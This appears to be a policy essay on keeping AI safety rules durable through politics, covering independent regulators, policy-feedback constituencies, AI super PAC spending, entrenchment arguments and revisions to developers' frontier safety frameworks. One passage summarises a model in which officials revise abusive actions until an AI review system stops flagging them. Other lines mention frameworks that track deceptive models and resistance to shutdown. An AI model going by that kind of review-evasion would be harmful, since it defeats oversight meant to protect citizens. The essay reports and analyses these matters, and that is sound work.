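Independence protects a regulator's bad decisions as well as its good ones. If an AI commission blocked useful models or approved dangerous ones, voters could not replace its members at the next election. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) observes that independent commissions wrote rules with the force of law from outside the ordinary chain of presidential accountability. The Supreme Court has said that insulating an agency from the president does not insulate it from politics, since doing so tends to give members of Congress more influence. AI companies could also try to win over commissioners who expect to work in the industry later.

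Sotomayor replied that FTC commissioners were never free of control. The president chose the chair and could dismiss members for neglect or misconduct, Congress controlled the budget, and courts reviewed decisions. The agency's priorities shifted between administrations. This is a good answer to the charge that commissioners answered to nobody, but it also means independence never gave complete protection from elections.

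Another reply is to limit what an independent body decides. Britain's government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should insulate an agency only if they can give it a clear goal and monitor its performance. AI safety does not yet meet that test well, because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable and what counts as evidence of it. Measuring whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is a narrower task, and better suited to an independent body than deciding whether to ban the model. Elected officials would still decide on the ban and could ignore the measurements, but if the evaluators had a legal right to publish, voters would at least know what the officials had ignored.

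## Can safety rules build a constituency that defends them?

A legal right to publish test results protects the public only if somebody objects when officials ignore the results. Statutes and independent agencies can slow a hostile government, but they do not make neglecting a rule politically damaging. Organised supporters can, and political scientists study where they come from as part of policy feedback, the effect of a policy on later politics. For example, a policy can create groups that defend or attack it.

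### How policies create allies and enemies

Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes how policies give people resources and incentives, as well as information about what the government is doing for or to them. Social Security, the American public pension, does both. Retired people receive a monthly payment that they can trace to one programme, and the groups that lobby for them grew along with it. People also plan around a policy, for instance by saving less because they expect a pension, which makes later cuts more painful.

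Feedback can also destroy a policy. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare to cover older people's catastrophic medical costs and charged better-off members an extra tax. Many of them already had similar insurance, and the tax began before the new drug benefit did. Congress repealed the law 16 months after passing it, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik studied major reforms meant to benefit the broad public, which narrow interests usually resist. He found that the reforms that lasted broke up the political arrangements behind the old policy and led people to invest on the assumption that the new one would stay.

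Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress removed those powers in stages and closed the Board at the end of 1984, so airlines that missed its protection had no agency left to lobby. New carriers entered the market and older ones spent heavily on hub airports, which gave the airlines conflicting interests. *Creating Competitive Markets* (Landy and Levin, 2007) reports that Congress also won over some opponents with regional subsidies. Deregulation survived a transition that *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes as long and bumpy, with losses for some groups.

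The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed dozens of tax breaks and used the money to lower rates. But the lobbies that had won the old breaks and the congressional committees that had granted them remained, and few businesses depended on the tax code staying simple. *Reforms at Risk* recounts how politicians of both parties added new breaks for capital gains, education savings and energy over the next twenty years.

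Berry, Burden and Howell tied a programme's survival to whether the coalition that passed it stayed strong. Patashnik argues instead that the most resilient reforms create new alliances. If so, an AI law could outlast its sponsors' defeat by giving some of their opponents' supporters a reason to keep it. But his evidence comes from case studies, some with mixed results. In *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008) discusses changes to government purchasing that he had helped to lead. The changes gained support from career staff and new technology suppliers, but the old interest groups remained and members of Congress still had an incentive to focus on scandals.

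### Why prevention is a hard case

Suppose a testing rule prevents $10 billion of expected damage a year, spread evenly over 340 million Americans, and costs five developers $1 billion in total. The benefit is ten times the cost, but each American gains only about $29, which hardly justifies the time needed to follow the issue. Each developer, meanwhile, loses $200 million and can afford permanent lobbyists. Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

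Voters may also fail to reward a benefit they cannot see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage.

Safety rules sometimes gain defenders after a disaster. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people. The victims' families lobbied Congress, which in 2010 raised the flying experience normally required of airline co-pilots from 250 hours to 1,500. The families and the main pilots' union have resisted attempts to relax the rule ever since. An AI safety law that prevented disasters would not create a group of bereaved families to defend it.

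### Health insurance in 2017 and clean energy in 2025

By the time Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, about 20 million people had gained health insurance. Thirty-one states had accepted federal money to expand Medicaid, the public scheme for people with low incomes. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House's repeal bill would leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026. Doctors, hospitals and AARP, the largest lobby for older Americans, opposed repeal, and so did some Republican governors, including John Kasich of Ohio. Repeal failed in the Senate by one vote, which is consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it.

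The parts of the Affordable Care Act that Republicans and Democrats later removed are better evidence. Congress ended the penalty for going without insurance, then in 2019 repealed the taxes on medical devices and on expensive employer health plans. The tax on health plans had never taken effect. These provisions helped to pay for the Act or make it work, but people experienced them only as costs. Most AI safety duties would be more like these taxes than like the insurance the Act provided.

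The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits for wind and solar power, batteries and electric cars. Its supporters expected the new factories to protect it, since most of the announced investment was in Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits. Almost all of them voted that July for the budget law that ended the electric car purchase credit within three months and set tight deadlines for new wind and solar projects. The House passed the final bill by 218 to 214, so it would have failed on a tie if two of its Republican supporters had voted against it.

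Several differences could explain why the health law fared better:

- Repeal would have taken insurance from people who already had it, whereas many of the clean-energy jobs did not exist yet.
- The main insurance benefits had been running for more than three years. The energy law was less than three years old, and large factories take years to build.
- The 2017 bills were about little except health care. In 2025 the credits were one part of a bill to extend Trump's tax cuts, and cutting them helped to pay for it.
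- Energy companies had separate credits, so Congress could divide them. Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects kept most of theirs, and Congress extended a fuel credit that ethanol producers can claim.

Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. The 2025 law also cut federal Medicaid spending by roughly $900 billion over ten years, which shows that even a large group of existing beneficiaries could not protect all its gains in a tax bill that the majority badly wanted. A duty to test AI models would be safer from a budget bill than a grant or a tax credit.

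### Who might defend AI safety rules

| Group | What it could gain | How its interests may differ from safety |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators and auditors | Fees from compulsory tests and audits | Developers may choose and pay them |
| Insurers | Incident data for setting prices; fewer large claims | They can refuse to cover AI risks instead |
| Security firms | Sales of protection for model weights | They gain little from tests for loss of control |
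| Developers that already comply | Rivals have to bear the same costs | They may favour rules that suit their own methods |
| Unions | Protection for workers who report dangers; more say over AI at work | Their main concern is jobs |
| Parents' groups | Safer products for children | They may accept a deal that drops rules on frontier models |
| State officials | Power to write and enforce their own rules | They may defend state power whatever the rules contain |

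State officials have the best record of defending AI rules so far. Before the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress opposing it. The news site NOTUS attributes the failure of two attempts to limit state laws that year to bipartisan opposition. Like the governors who defended Medicaid, these officials were protecting something Congress proposed to take from them. In this case it was their own authority, so they might not fight as hard for a federal testing programme.

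Auditors could become a stronger constituency if more governments follow Illinois in requiring annual outside audits of frontier developers. Accounting offers a precedent. After the Enron fraud, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made listed companies pay outside auditors to check their financial controls. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares, over the audit profession's objections, but kept the requirement for larger companies.

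Insurers are less certain to defend safety rules. In 2025 some American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. An insurer that covers no AI accidents has little reason to lobby for rules that prevent them, unless a law requires developers to carry insurance.

### Election money

The AI industry's political money supports both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant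 backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an online spending tracker, puts that network's spending at $37.6 million across 50 races. Citation Needed's *Public First* counted $23.3 million across 14 races before the general election. Advocates of safety rules therefore have substantial money, but much of it depends on Anthropic and its employees. The tracker also mentions critics who suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its own business. These totals are incomplete because, as Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* stresses, companies can also give to groups that do not disclose their donors. Chenoweth's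 *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) reported that another $20 million or more had gone to state-level races by August, mostly from Meta and Google.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on him at $21.3 million. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent more supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Industry money may have helped defeat an author of the law without producing a member of Congress who opposed it.

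In the general election, Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost. The network had otherwise concentrated on safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

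Spending on safe seats makes a committee's record look better than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which it backed a favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by the two industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the two industries' money came from crypto, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans overall, so the losses do not show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money.

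Public anger about AI mattered in some places, but much of it concerned data centres. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that opposition to them had influenced important races. People who object to a data centre's electricity use may care little about whether officials test frontier models. In July, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

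Money can also influence legislators without changing who wins. White argues that much of the crypto industry's power came from lawmakers' fear of its committees. Election results don't show when a member drops an AI bill to avoid attack advertisements, so the losses of 2026 may understate what the spending achieved. However, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that the industry's spending had made AI more visible to voters. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Public First's parent group raised $20 million in ten days that June. Its organisers, who had an obvious interest in saying so, attributed this to a backlash against the industry's campaigns.

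### Writing a law that people would miss

Grants for testing laboratories in many states would give universities, local employers and their representatives something to lose. The clean-energy case suggests paying the grants early, since people defend jobs they already have more readily than jobs that have only been announced. Compulsory audits create paid work without annual government funding, although Congress can still narrow the requirement, as it did for small companies' accounts.

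If developers had to describe in public incident reports how a test caught a dangerous fault before release, voters could see a benefit of safety rules that normally stays hidden. California's law offers only a weak version of this, because the state's emergency office will publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. More detailed reports, however, could reveal vulnerabilities or discourage developers from looking for faults.

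Whistleblower rights give employees a personal stake in a law, and rewards can give their lawyers one too. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Lawyers who handle these cases have organised to defend the Act. The draft Great American AI Act would compensate mistreated whistleblowers but give them no share of penalties, so it would probably create a smaller lobby than the False Claims Act has.

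The Medicare repeal of 1989 is a reason to provide benefits before imposing costs, but delaying developers' duties gives them more time to seek repeal. Congress could start the grants and incident reports at once and phase in the more expensive audits. It could also divide the opposition by sparing small developers the heaviest duties, as the FRONTIER Act does. Large developers that had already paid to comply might then prefer to keep the law, especially if repeal would help rivals that had not.

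A constituency that profits from a rule may defend it even when the rule is poor. Both pilots in the Colgan crash had more than 1,500 flying hours, so the experience requirement would not have disqualified either of them. Regional airlines blame the requirement for pilot shortages, while members of the pilots' union benefit because it limits competition for their jobs. Similarly, when Congress extended the clean-fuel credit in 2025, it told officials to stop counting emissions from land cleared for crops. That helps ethanol producers but makes the credit reflect climate benefit less accurately.

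Patashnik suggests that in one sense "even a durable 'bad' policy is better than a fragile 'good' one", because people can plan around it. That is less persuasive for AI testing, where an outdated test could give officials false confidence in a dangerous model. A law can reduce this problem if it requires developers to show that they have controlled a risk but doesn't specify which test they must use. Auditors would then keep their customers when a better test replaced the old one. Making evaluators compete for grants every few years would also help remove weak ones, but it would leave evaluators with less to lose and so less reason to fight for the law.

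## How far should AI safety rules be protected from later majorities?

Supporters who defend a rule make it harder to repeal, but also harder to correct. Legal entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary policy, has the same drawback. American courts would not let Congress bind its successors this way, but constitutions and treaties can, so the question remains whether anyone should entrench AI safety rules.

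### Tying the government to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begs for release. Philosophers call this precommitment, a calm decision that blocks a worse one later. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes Spinoza, who compared Ulysses to kings who told their judges to disregard any royal command that broke established law.

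A government writing AI safety rules can foresee that a successor facing an election or competition from China may want to drop costly tests. On the Ulysses view, lawmakers should make those tests hard to drop while they can still think clearly.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes thought the argument could hold even if voters were rational. *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy* (Consani, 2015) quotes his claim that "collective self-binding can be an instrument of collective self-rule". A minimum wage law stops workers from agreeing to work for less, which may help them get what they want. Similarly, developers that would each prefer to test carefully might welcome a rule that none of them could escape by lobbying the next government.

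The interests of future people are another reason to protect AI safety rules from later majorities. People born in 2050 cannot vote against a repeal in 2029, but they would suffer much of the harm if it led to a lasting catastrophe. Restoring the rule later would not undo a catastrophe that happened while it was gone. This argument is much weaker for harms that people can repair, such as those from a biased hiring system.

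### The claims of the living

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", so the dead have no right to govern it. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution naturally expires after that time. He thought a power to repeal old laws was not enough, because factions, bribery and procedural checks can stop a majority from using it.

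Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that automatic expiry could leave a country without a government, encourage factions and make property insecure. He argued that people who do not object to an old law can reasonably be taken to accept it. He also pointed out that some debts, such as those incurred to repel an invasion, benefit people not yet born. But he liked Jefferson's principle as a restraint on "imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens" on later generations.

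Jefferson's principle counts against entrenching rules. It also counts against letting the living take risks that could ruin the world for their successors, because usufruct is a right to use property without destroying it. Future people could suffer from a catastrophe, or from an obsolete rule that they had no part in making and that delayed a useful medicine.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejected the comparison with Ulysses. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out two of his objections. The first is that Ulysses is one man whose calm self overrules his enchanted self, whereas citizens disagree in good faith, and an earlier majority is no saner than a later one. The second is that Ulysses' crew followed an exact instruction, whereas judges must interpret abstract principles and so exercise power of their own. An official deciding in 2035 whether a company's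 risk controls are "adequate" would be in the judges' position. Waldron added that a delay could deal with short panics and would leave the final decision with the majority.

Jon Elster, the Norwegian theorist who popularised the Ulysses comparison in 1979, later doubted it too. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, recalls his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, saying that people in politics want to tie other people's hands and never their own. Elster thought the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. A party that entrenches an AI law shortly before losing power is mainly binding its opponents.

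Kis defends precommitment on the grounds that some procedures are more likely than others to produce good decisions, and that a community can bind itself to those. His argument does not assume that anyone becomes irrational. He adds that Waldron's objections would also rule out elected parliaments, because representatives use their own judgement and may disagree with most voters. His reasoning is a good defence of entrenching a procedure, such as independent testing before release, but it gives much less support to entrenching a particular decision, such as which models need tests.

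### A number that aged in three years

Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below that threshold. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers.

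*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Developers could therefore match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold regime attaches duties to the computing power a model uses while it answers.

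Experts do not agree on a better number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared proposals for international AI treaties and found that four would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOPs, a thousandfold difference. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that 10²⁵ was about one-hundredth of the computation used to train the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Laboratories usually keep their training figures secret, so legislators have had little evidence for choosing a threshold. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

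If Congress had somehow entrenched Biden's threshold in 2023, the law would now miss most of a leading developer's new models, and supporters of AI safety would be trying to change it.

### Weighing a mistaken repeal against a frozen error

A simple test compares the two ways of going wrong. Entrench a rule if

p × L > q × M,

where p is the chance that a later government repeals the rule by mistake, L is the loss if it does, q is the chance that the rule turns out to be wrong, and M is the loss from being stuck with it.

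With p = 0.4, L = 100, q = 0.3 and M = 80, the expected loss from a mistaken repeal is 40 and the expected loss from a frozen error is 24, so the test favours entrenchment. If knowledge is changing quickly and q rises to 0.6, the expected loss from a frozen error rises to 48 and the test favours leaving the rule open. If the harm from repeal is also irreversible, so that L doubles to 200, the expected loss from a mistaken repeal rises to 80 and the test favours entrenchment again.

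Advanced AI can cause irreversible harm, and knowledge about it changes quickly, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about entrenchment. Irreversibility can also be a reason against entrenching a rule. If an obsolete test leads officials to approve a catastrophic model, M could be as large as L. If both are 200 and q is 0.6, the figures are 80 and 120, and the rule should stay open to change.

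The test gives different results for different parts of one law. Suppose a duty to report dangerous incidents has a 2 per cent chance of becoming wrong each year, and a compute threshold has a 30 per cent chance. Over four years, those chances rise to about 8 per cent and 76 per cent. With the original values for p, L and M, the expected loss is about 6 from freezing the duty and 61 from freezing the threshold. The loss from mistaken repeal is 40, so only the duty deserves protection.

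In practice, entrenchment does not always prevent a mistaken repeal or a correction, although the test has so far assumed that it does. For example, an administration can leave an entrenched law unenforced. If entrenchment cuts the chance of losing the rule only from 0.4 to 0.3, and cuts the chance of correcting an error from 1 to 0.5, the first example no longer justifies it. With the other figures unchanged, entrenchment reduces the expected loss from mistaken repeal by 0.1 × 100 = 10 but increases the expected loss from uncorrected errors by 0.3 × 0.5 × 80 = 12.

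Waldron's objection also applies to the choice of numbers. Supporters of a rule will think its repeal would probably be a mistake, while opponents will think the rule itself is a mistake. An opponent who put p at 0.2 and q at 0.6 would get 20 against 48. The two sides can use the test to find where they disagree, but not to decide whose estimates to use.

### When an illiberal government inherits the safeguards

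The test treats the rule's contents as the main source of error, but a sound procedure can also become dangerous if the wrong people later take control of it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models this risk for AI that governments use in their own administration, such as a system that reviews cases and drafts decisions. The model does not cover rules for AI developers.

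It has three stages:

1. Laws, organisational design and long-term investment set the safeguards.
2. Under pressure to save time and money, institutions choose how much work to pass through AI-assisted review and how far to standardise that review.
3. A new executive inherits the system and may be an autocrat.

An autocrat can break the law openly, which succeeds with probability F₀. Or officials can draft an abusive action, see whether the review system flags it, and revise it until it passes. Peterson calls the line between what passes and what gets flagged the "alignment surface". In a traditional bureaucracy, an executive who wants to turn an agency against political opponents must persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or leak. A standardised AI system gives more predictable answers and removes much of that resistance.

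In the main version of the model, the combined chance that the autocrat succeeds is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × exp(−μ), with μ = μ₀ + ηxs.

Here x is the share of official work that goes through the system, s is how standardised the review is, μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists anyway, and η is larger when safeguards are weak.

Standardisation makes open abuse easier to detect, which lowers F₀, but it also makes hidden abuse easier, which raises μ. For illustration, let μ₀ = 0, ηx = 0.5 and F₀ = 0.6 × (1 − s)², where s is the degree of standardisation. The autocrat's overall chance of success is 60 per cent with no standardisation and falls to about 34 per cent at s = 0.5. At s = 1 open abuse never works, but hidden abuse brings the overall chance back up to 39 per cent. Peterson proves that such a turning point exists when hidden abuse eventually grows faster than open abuse declines.

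A temporary budget crisis can also push a government to automate beyond a safe level. Later democratic governments may then reverse only part of that automation because rebuilding the system is expensive.

These results come from a model, not from observing any government. They depend on the assumptions that the law leaves many cases unclear, that standardisation makes loopholes easier to find, and that each further round of standardisation deters less open abuse than the last. Peterson accepts that clearer rules may instead close the loopholes, and an appendix shows that the turning point can then disappear. The paper also makes testable predictions. One is that, after a change of power, more disputed actions should pass official review in agencies that use AI widely.

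Peterson proposes limiting how often political leaders can resubmit an action, separating the people who evaluate it from those who carry it out, and letting courts or others reverse abuses quickly, but does not recommend keeping fewer records. A licensing system for frontier models could carry a similar danger, because a government hostile to one company could learn which safety reasons the courts accept and use them to refuse that company a licence. Anyone entrenching such a system should therefore protect a company's right to a prompt appeal as firmly as the government's power to refuse a licence.

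### Protecting duties but not thresholds

As a compromise between full entrenchment and none, lawmakers can make the basic duties hard to change and the technical details easy to change. The EU's AI Act puts duties in legislation but lets the European Commission change the compute threshold without full approval from the European Parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains. The threshold, 10²⁵ operations, creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Under Article 51, in the text reproduced by DATUREX, the Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities.

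The Commission has been slow to use this flexibility. It listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, so the worry in Europe was that it would cover too many models, the opposite of McCandlish's complaint about 10²⁶. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in October, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). Meanwhile, legislators used an ordinary law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), to postpone some of the Act's duties, which were supposed to be harder to change than the threshold.

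The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a better record. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. They originally agreed to halve the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to 1996. AI regulators would probably find it harder to agree on updates, because the protocol's members were helped by scientists who could measure the ozone layer and companies that were developing substitutes.

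### Expiry dates with compulsory reviews

Jefferson's idea survives in sunset clauses, which end a law or agency on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Texas has applied them to most state agencies since 1977. A commission reviews each agency, usually every 12 years, and recommends whether to keep, change or abolish it. Through this process, legislators have abolished or merged dozens of agencies and have had to look at others they might have ignored.

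Automatic expiry can also remove a regulator that few people want to remove. In 2019 Texas legislators disagreed over whether to move the state's plumbing regulator into a larger department, and the session ended without a law to renew it. Governor Greg Abbott kept the board operating with an executive order based on his disaster powers after Hurricane Harvey, and legislators renewed it in 2021. Madison had warned Jefferson about such gaps. An AI law could keep the compulsory review but let the duties continue if legislators failed to act, which would preserve most of the benefit without the gap.

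### Supermajorities for weakening only

California's Proposition 98, which voters approved in 1988, guarantees a minimum level of funding for schools and community colleges. Legislators can spend more through the ordinary budget process, but they need a two-thirds vote in both houses to suspend the guarantee for a year. They did so in 2004 and 2010, when the state was short of money. After a suspension, the state must gradually restore the lost funding as its finances recover. The rule has made cuts harder and usually temporary, though it has not prevented them in a crisis.

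School funding is a single number, so everyone can tell whether a change weakens the guarantee, but this is harder to judge for AI rules. Replacing a compute threshold with a test of dangerous capabilities might exempt some large models from regulation and cover some smaller ones. Someone would have to decide whether this counted as weakening, and a minority could block a useful update by insisting that it did. Because only weakening the rules would require a large majority, a narrow majority could also add burdens that a later narrow majority could not remove.

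### Making a government wait

Waldron preferred to answer panics with delay. Sweden imposes a long delay on changes to its fundamental laws, which parliament can normally amend only by approving the same text twice, with a general election in between. Parliament has still passed reforms, including a broad revision of the constitution that it approved before and after the 2010 election. It also approved an amendment allowing tighter limits on freedom of association for groups involved in terrorism before and after the 2022 election, even though that election brought in a new government.

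A similar rule could protect AI safety duties from one hostile government. If each election has a 20 per cent chance of producing a majority that would repeal a duty, an ordinary law has about a 51 per cent chance of surviving three elections. If repeal required two such majorities in a row, and the elections were independent, the chance would rise to about 93 per cent. The true figure would be lower because governments often win re-election. A majority that kept winning could still repeal the duty, which answers part of Jefferson's objection.

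The same delay would be far too long for a compute threshold, because the number could be badly out of date before the next election.

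## Are companies' own safety commitments steadier than government policy?

Volatility counts against government leadership on AI safety only if someone else would be steadier. The obvious candidates are AI developers, several of which have published policies on catastrophic risk since 2023. They don't face elections, and their founders can run them for decades. But a board can change a company's policy in a single meeting, and developers compete with rivals that release new models several times a year.

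### Three years of revisions

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards if a model gained certain capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

The table lists the main changes, drawing largely on the companies' own documents: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which logs every version. It also includes Google's AI Principles, a broader statement the company adopted in 2018 after employees protested its work for the Pentagon.

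| Date | Policy | What changed | Reason the company gave | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Added a threshold for models that speed up AI research; extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing | Mixed |
| February 2025 | Google's AI Principles | Dropped a pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms | Democracies should lead in a global competition | Weaker |
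| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Recommended security levels for model weights; added an approach to deceptive models | Work with outside experts | Stronger |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Allowed release of "high" risk models with safeguards; stopped tracking persuasion; allowed looser rules if a rival releases a dangerous model first | A sharper focus on the most important risks | Mostly weaker |
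| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Excluded more kinds of insider from its security standard | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main threat | Weaker |
| September 2025 and April 2026 | Google DeepMind, versions 3.0 and 3.1 | Added manipulation and resistance to shutdown; then raised the security standard | Staying ahead of emerging risks | Stronger |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Dropped the promise to pause; added public safety goals and regular risk reports | One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone | Weaker on pausing, stronger on disclosure |
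| April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.2 | Let the trust that elects most of its board demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None in the changelog | Stronger |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Guaranteed unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; required public notice of redactions | Some findings were too sensitive to share widely in a growing company | Mixed |

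Anthropic made the largest reversal in February 2026. Its original policy, as PC Gamer quoted it, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments. It also argued that if one careful developer paused and the rest did not, the least careful would set the pace of development.

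Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and a promise nobody could keep would not have protected anyone. But the company acknowledges that the old promise applied regardless of what its rivals did, and it made the change before its models reached the levels at which complying would have been hardest. This resembles time inconsistency, since the promise was easy to keep in 2023 and might have become very hard to keep by 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as an abandonment of earlier commitments.

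Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every close competitor can make such a case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. It doesn't promise to delay in a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where commercial pressure to continue would be greatest, but it says it would strongly consider pausing.

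Part of the apparent loosening of OpenAI's policy comes from a change in how it labels risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. But that score measured risk after safeguards, while the new categories describe what a model can do before them. The clause about rivals does loosen the policy, because OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical" risk model if another laboratory had already released a similar one. An independent review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version better organised but too vague about safeguards to be much of a commitment.

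Google DeepMind's framework has mostly become stricter. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, called the April 2026 update an improvement but noted that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

The promises that companies dropped lasted longer than Biden's 2023 executive order, which was in force for less than 15 months. OpenAI's "medium" limit lasted almost 16 months, Anthropic's pause promise 29 months and Google's pledge on weapons more than six years. None lasted as long as the Export Control Reform Act, a statute in force since 2018.

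### When both protections fail together

Company promises would still be a useful hedge against government reversals if the two failed at different times. Suppose a government rule and a company promise each have a 40 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both fail 16 per cent of the time. But if the promise fails 70 per cent of the time when the rule fails, and 20 per cent of the time when the rule survives, both fail 28 per cent of the time, even though the promise's overall chance of failing is still 40 per cent.

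Some evidence links federal politics to changes in companies' commitments. The clearest cases of weakened commitments in the table all came after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed both competition and a lack of effective regulation for dropping its pause promise. But Google DeepMind tightened its framework over the same period, so federal politics did not affect every company the same way.

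Regulation can also restore a promise that a company has dropped. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025, it said it would handle the problem through its terms of service. In May 2026 it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework's risk tiers include harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

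### Promises made to governments

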